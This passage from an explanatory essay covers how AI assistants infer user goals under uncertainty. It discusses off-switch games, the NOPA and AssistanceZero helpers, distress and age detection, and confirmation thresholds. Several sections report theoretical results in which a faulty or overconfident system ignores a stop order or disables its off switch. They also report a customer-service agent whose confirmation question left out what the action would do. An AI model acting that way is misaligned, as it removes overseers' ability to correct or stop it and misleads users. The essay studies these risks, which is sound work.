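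The opposite mistake, underconfidence, loses less. An assistant that assumes σ is 2 when it should be 0.5 takes a penalty of 0.1 to ask a question worth 0.004, a net loss of just under 0.10. However underconfident the assistant is, an unnecessary question can't lose more than the penalty for asking, as long as the person answers correctly. The loss from failing to ask a necessary question has no such limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still warn designers against exaggerating uncertainty, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched the true amount, and exaggerating it did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

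### When asking is not the best choice

The argument for deferring assumes that the person's answer is reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The more certain the assistant is, the less human error it takes to make asking pointless. If the assistant's estimate of an action's value has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2, and asking takes no time or effort, asking is worthwhile until the person gives the opposite of the right answer 22% of the time. With σ = 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.4%. An overconfident assistant therefore has less reason to ask and less reason to accept the answer.

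Neth points out that the same problem arises when the person answers correctly but the assistant mishears. Neth also questions whether an assistant would always value information. The proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard, so a real assistant will approximate it. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there are situations in which it expects to do better by refusing free information. It is hard to tell how common those situations are.

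*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the objection that is probably most damaging for an assistant that takes shortcuts. In its example, a programming error gives a system a 10% chance of having one sign reversed in its model of what the person values. In half of those cases, the error makes the system take an action that leaves the person worse off by 50, when the most the person could gain is 2. The average loss of 2.5 outweighs any possible benefit. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty model rates continuing as certainly right and the system ignores the order to stop. Programming the system to obey that order regardless of its model restores a positive average of 0.9, unless the system can avoid situations in which the person could stop it.

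Carey expects errors like this because Bayesian reasoning about everything a person might value is intractable, so designers will have to use heuristics and approximations. The gain from asking depends on the assistant's estimate of its uncertainty. If an approximation makes that estimate too low, it removes the assistant's reason to let anyone correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty will always disable its off switch or otherwise fail to defer.

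Even a perfectly rational person may not be the best one to decide, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values:

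| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the person can go only by the computer's version. Their best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. With only that question available, the assistant does best by running the older code without asking, since its worst result is mild, and asking about the newer code, for an average of 1.75. If the assistant also says which version the code is for when it asks, the person can allow exactly the right cases, and the average rises to 2.

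A question is therefore more useful when the assistant also passes on what it knows. When the customer-service agent asked a shopper to confirm a cancellation without mentioning that it would cancel the whole order, its question was almost useless. Telling people more is not a complete solution, though, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which the ideal assistant defers less often when the person is better informed.

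Obedience also has a downside when people make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of a person's preferences can do better by acting on those preferences than by following every instruction. Most coding assistants would help the programmer in the wrong Python environment more by questioning the request than by carrying it out. All these results are proofs about small invented games, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real assistant resists correction.

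### Helping before the goal is clear

Besides asking or guessing, an assistant can look for help that is useful under several goals. The household helper in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) works this way. A trained network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The helper drops a goal if the person does something outside the plan predicted for that goal, and draws a new set when none are left or after 15 steps.

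The helper then gives each small task, such as putting a plate on a table, this value:

value = share of goals that need the task × steps saved − steps the helper takes − penalty for disturbing the home

Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get a plate and the helper would need 10. Ignoring the penalty, the value of fetching the plate is 20 × the share of goals that need it − 10. If 90% of the goals need the plate, the value is 8. If only 40% do, the value is −2, so the helper is better off staying where it is. The helper can decide here without identifying the right goal.

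In one episode, a person has picked up two forks. The helper can infer that the person wants to set places for two, but not whether they will use the dining table or the coffee table. It fetches two plates and hands them to the person, who can put them on either table. The helper also puts back items that turn out to be unnecessary. A version that didn't put items back made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

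Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 household tasks in two simulated apartments it hadn't trained on. It sped up the tasks more than any alternative, including a helper that acted on the network's single most probable goal and one that ignored the person's goal and did whatever would help with the largest number of random goals. The advantage over the single-goal helper was greater when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, so keeping several possible goals helped more when the network's predictions were less accurate. Ten people tried the system over 40 trials, and the methods ranked in the same order, though a study of that size could easily miss moderate differences.

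*AssistanceZero* by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) has far more possible goals than NOPA's 661. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a game based on Minecraft, without seeing the plan. The 11-by-10-by-10 grid and ten types of block allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong block loses 1. If a block has a probability p of being right, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should place it only if p is above 0.5.

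The assistant mostly learned to do nothing when trained with PPO, a standard method that learns from rewards by trial and error. Early in training its guesses were usually wrong, so the clearest pattern in its rewards was that placing blocks lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues solved this by separating inference from action. Their network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose an action. The network also learns to imitate the search.

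The table shows results with a simulated person modelled on real players. The two comparison assistants copied human behaviour. One predicted the builder's next moves and acted only when confident, and the other had extra training on data from an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions the person took |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 2.3% | 240 |
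| Also copies an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In an earlier test with a simpler simulated person, the assistant performed just as well with the search switched off after training. The network could therefore choose helpful actions in one pass, even with far too many possible goals to list.

When real people tried the assistants, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. They were most impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. People could fix its mistakes in a few actions, and each correction gave it evidence about the plan. An assistant can learn this way only if the person sees the mistake and can still undo it.

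### Whether language models ask

Unlike NOPA and AssistanceZero, language models can ask questions in words. But they often seem not to ask when they should, judging by how rarely the coding agents that Ruan and colleagues studied adapted to flawed instructions.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame training models on human ratings. Raters usually compare single replies, so a question scores poorly, and the model gets no credit for the better answer that question makes possible in the next turn. This training also doesn't reward the model for tracking its uncertainty. They suggest training on whole conversations with a simulated user, hiding the user's task from the model and rewarding it only if the task is complete at the end. In principle, a model would then learn to ask whenever the answer was worth the extra turn. They haven't tested this on a language model.

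Part of the problem may be models' default behavior, since simple instructions improved their answers in both BASIS and the customer-service tests. But a general instruction to ask more would be crude, because it would also apply to requests that are already clear. To ask at the right times, a model needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and the tests of stated confidence suggest that models do this poorly.

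### Distress and age

For some inferences about users, one kind of error does much more harm than the other. A chatbot that misses signs that someone is suicidal could contribute to a death, while one that wrongly suspects distress may only reply more carefully than it needed to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

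When a condition is this rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people who don't have it. OpenAI's estimate didn't include error rates for detecting individual users, so suppose a detector catches 95% of the users who show these signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,425 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only one flagged user in eight would be showing the signs.

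A one-in-eight chance that a user is at risk justifies some responses but not others. If missing a case is 100 times as bad as giving an unneeded careful reply, the careful reply is justified whenever the probability is above 1%. Sending the conversation to a slower model, as OpenAI did in 2025, is a similarly mild response. Contacting someone's family is more serious. If an unneeded alert is half as bad as a missed case, the probability has to be above 33%, well above one in eight. A detector that reported 80% confidence for those same users would trigger the alert for all of them.

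Under OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, trained staff review possible signs of acute distress in a teenager before alerting the parents. This slow inference runs only on flagged cases and should make it more likely that an alert reflects real distress. OpenAI said that it would still rather raise an occasional false alarm than stay silent. A false alarm is harder to undo than an unnecessarily careful reply to an adult, who can carry on with the conversation, because a teenager can't take back a message to a parent. Users whom the detector misses have no remedy, because they aren't told that it missed them.

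Estimating age involves a similar choice. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a system to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, and adults can prove their age to restore full access. This default means that uncertainty mostly burdens adults. The company gave no error rates in its announcement, but even a low one would affect many people. If 10% of a million users were under 18 and the system misclassified 5% of the adults as minors, 45,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

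The remedy also produces errors if it relies on a photograph. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs that estimate age from faces in 2024, the best had an average error of about three years on a large set of photographs. An error of that size can easily cause a 20-year-old to be classified as under 18. An identity document is more reliable, but the user must hand over more personal information.

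The cautious default also protects only teenagers whose age the system is unsure about. If the system gives a 16-year-old a 98% chance of being an adult, it won't apply the default. Confident errors about teenagers are therefore the most important ones to measure. Overall accuracy could be high despite these errors, because most users are adults.

### Mistakes that people can and can't undo

The harm that researchers have measured in assistants that infer goals is mostly small. It includes slowdowns with the untrained helper in the MindZero study and interruptions in the robot-arm study. Some of the robot-arm users also disliked SAPS, a system in which they said their goals out loud, because it "often resisted their inputs", according to Fu and colleagues. Telling the robot the goal wasn't enough if the user couldn't easily override it. These harms were wasted minutes and annoyance, in simulations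 or at a table with a researcher present.

Most everyday errors by assistants are probably easy to undo, which supports the view that calibration matters less than speed. A programmer can undo an unwanted edit in seconds, and an assistant that asked before every edit would be exhausting to use.

The case is different for agents that send email or spend money. If a question costs c, always gets a correct answer, and prevents a mistake that would cost L, the assistant should act without asking only when:

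probability of being right > 1 − c/L

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds of the user's time. If undoing a wrong edit takes a minute, the assistant should act without asking once its confidence reaches 83%. If fixing a message sent to the wrong client takes an hour, the threshold rises to 99.7%. If the assistant's confidence is that high but it is right only 95% of the time, it will send messages without asking, and the user will spend an average of three minutes per message fixing mistakes instead of 10 seconds answering a question.

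This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of the goal-inference experiments described here tested an assistant on real payments or messages. But it shows why such an assistant would be difficult to trust. To establish that guesses at this level of confidence are right 99.7% of the time, a developer would need to see about 1,100 of them in a row without an error. Few developers will have that much evidence for each type of user and action. A fixed requirement to confirm payments and messages, whatever the assistant believes, avoids relying on an unchecked number, much as Carey's hard-coded stop command does.

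If the assistant must ask before every small purchase, users may start to approve without reading, and the assistant then learns very little from their answers. Designers can reduce the number of confirmations by making more actions reversible, for example by holding an email for a minute before sending it. The assistant can then act on its best guess while the user still has time to cancel the action.
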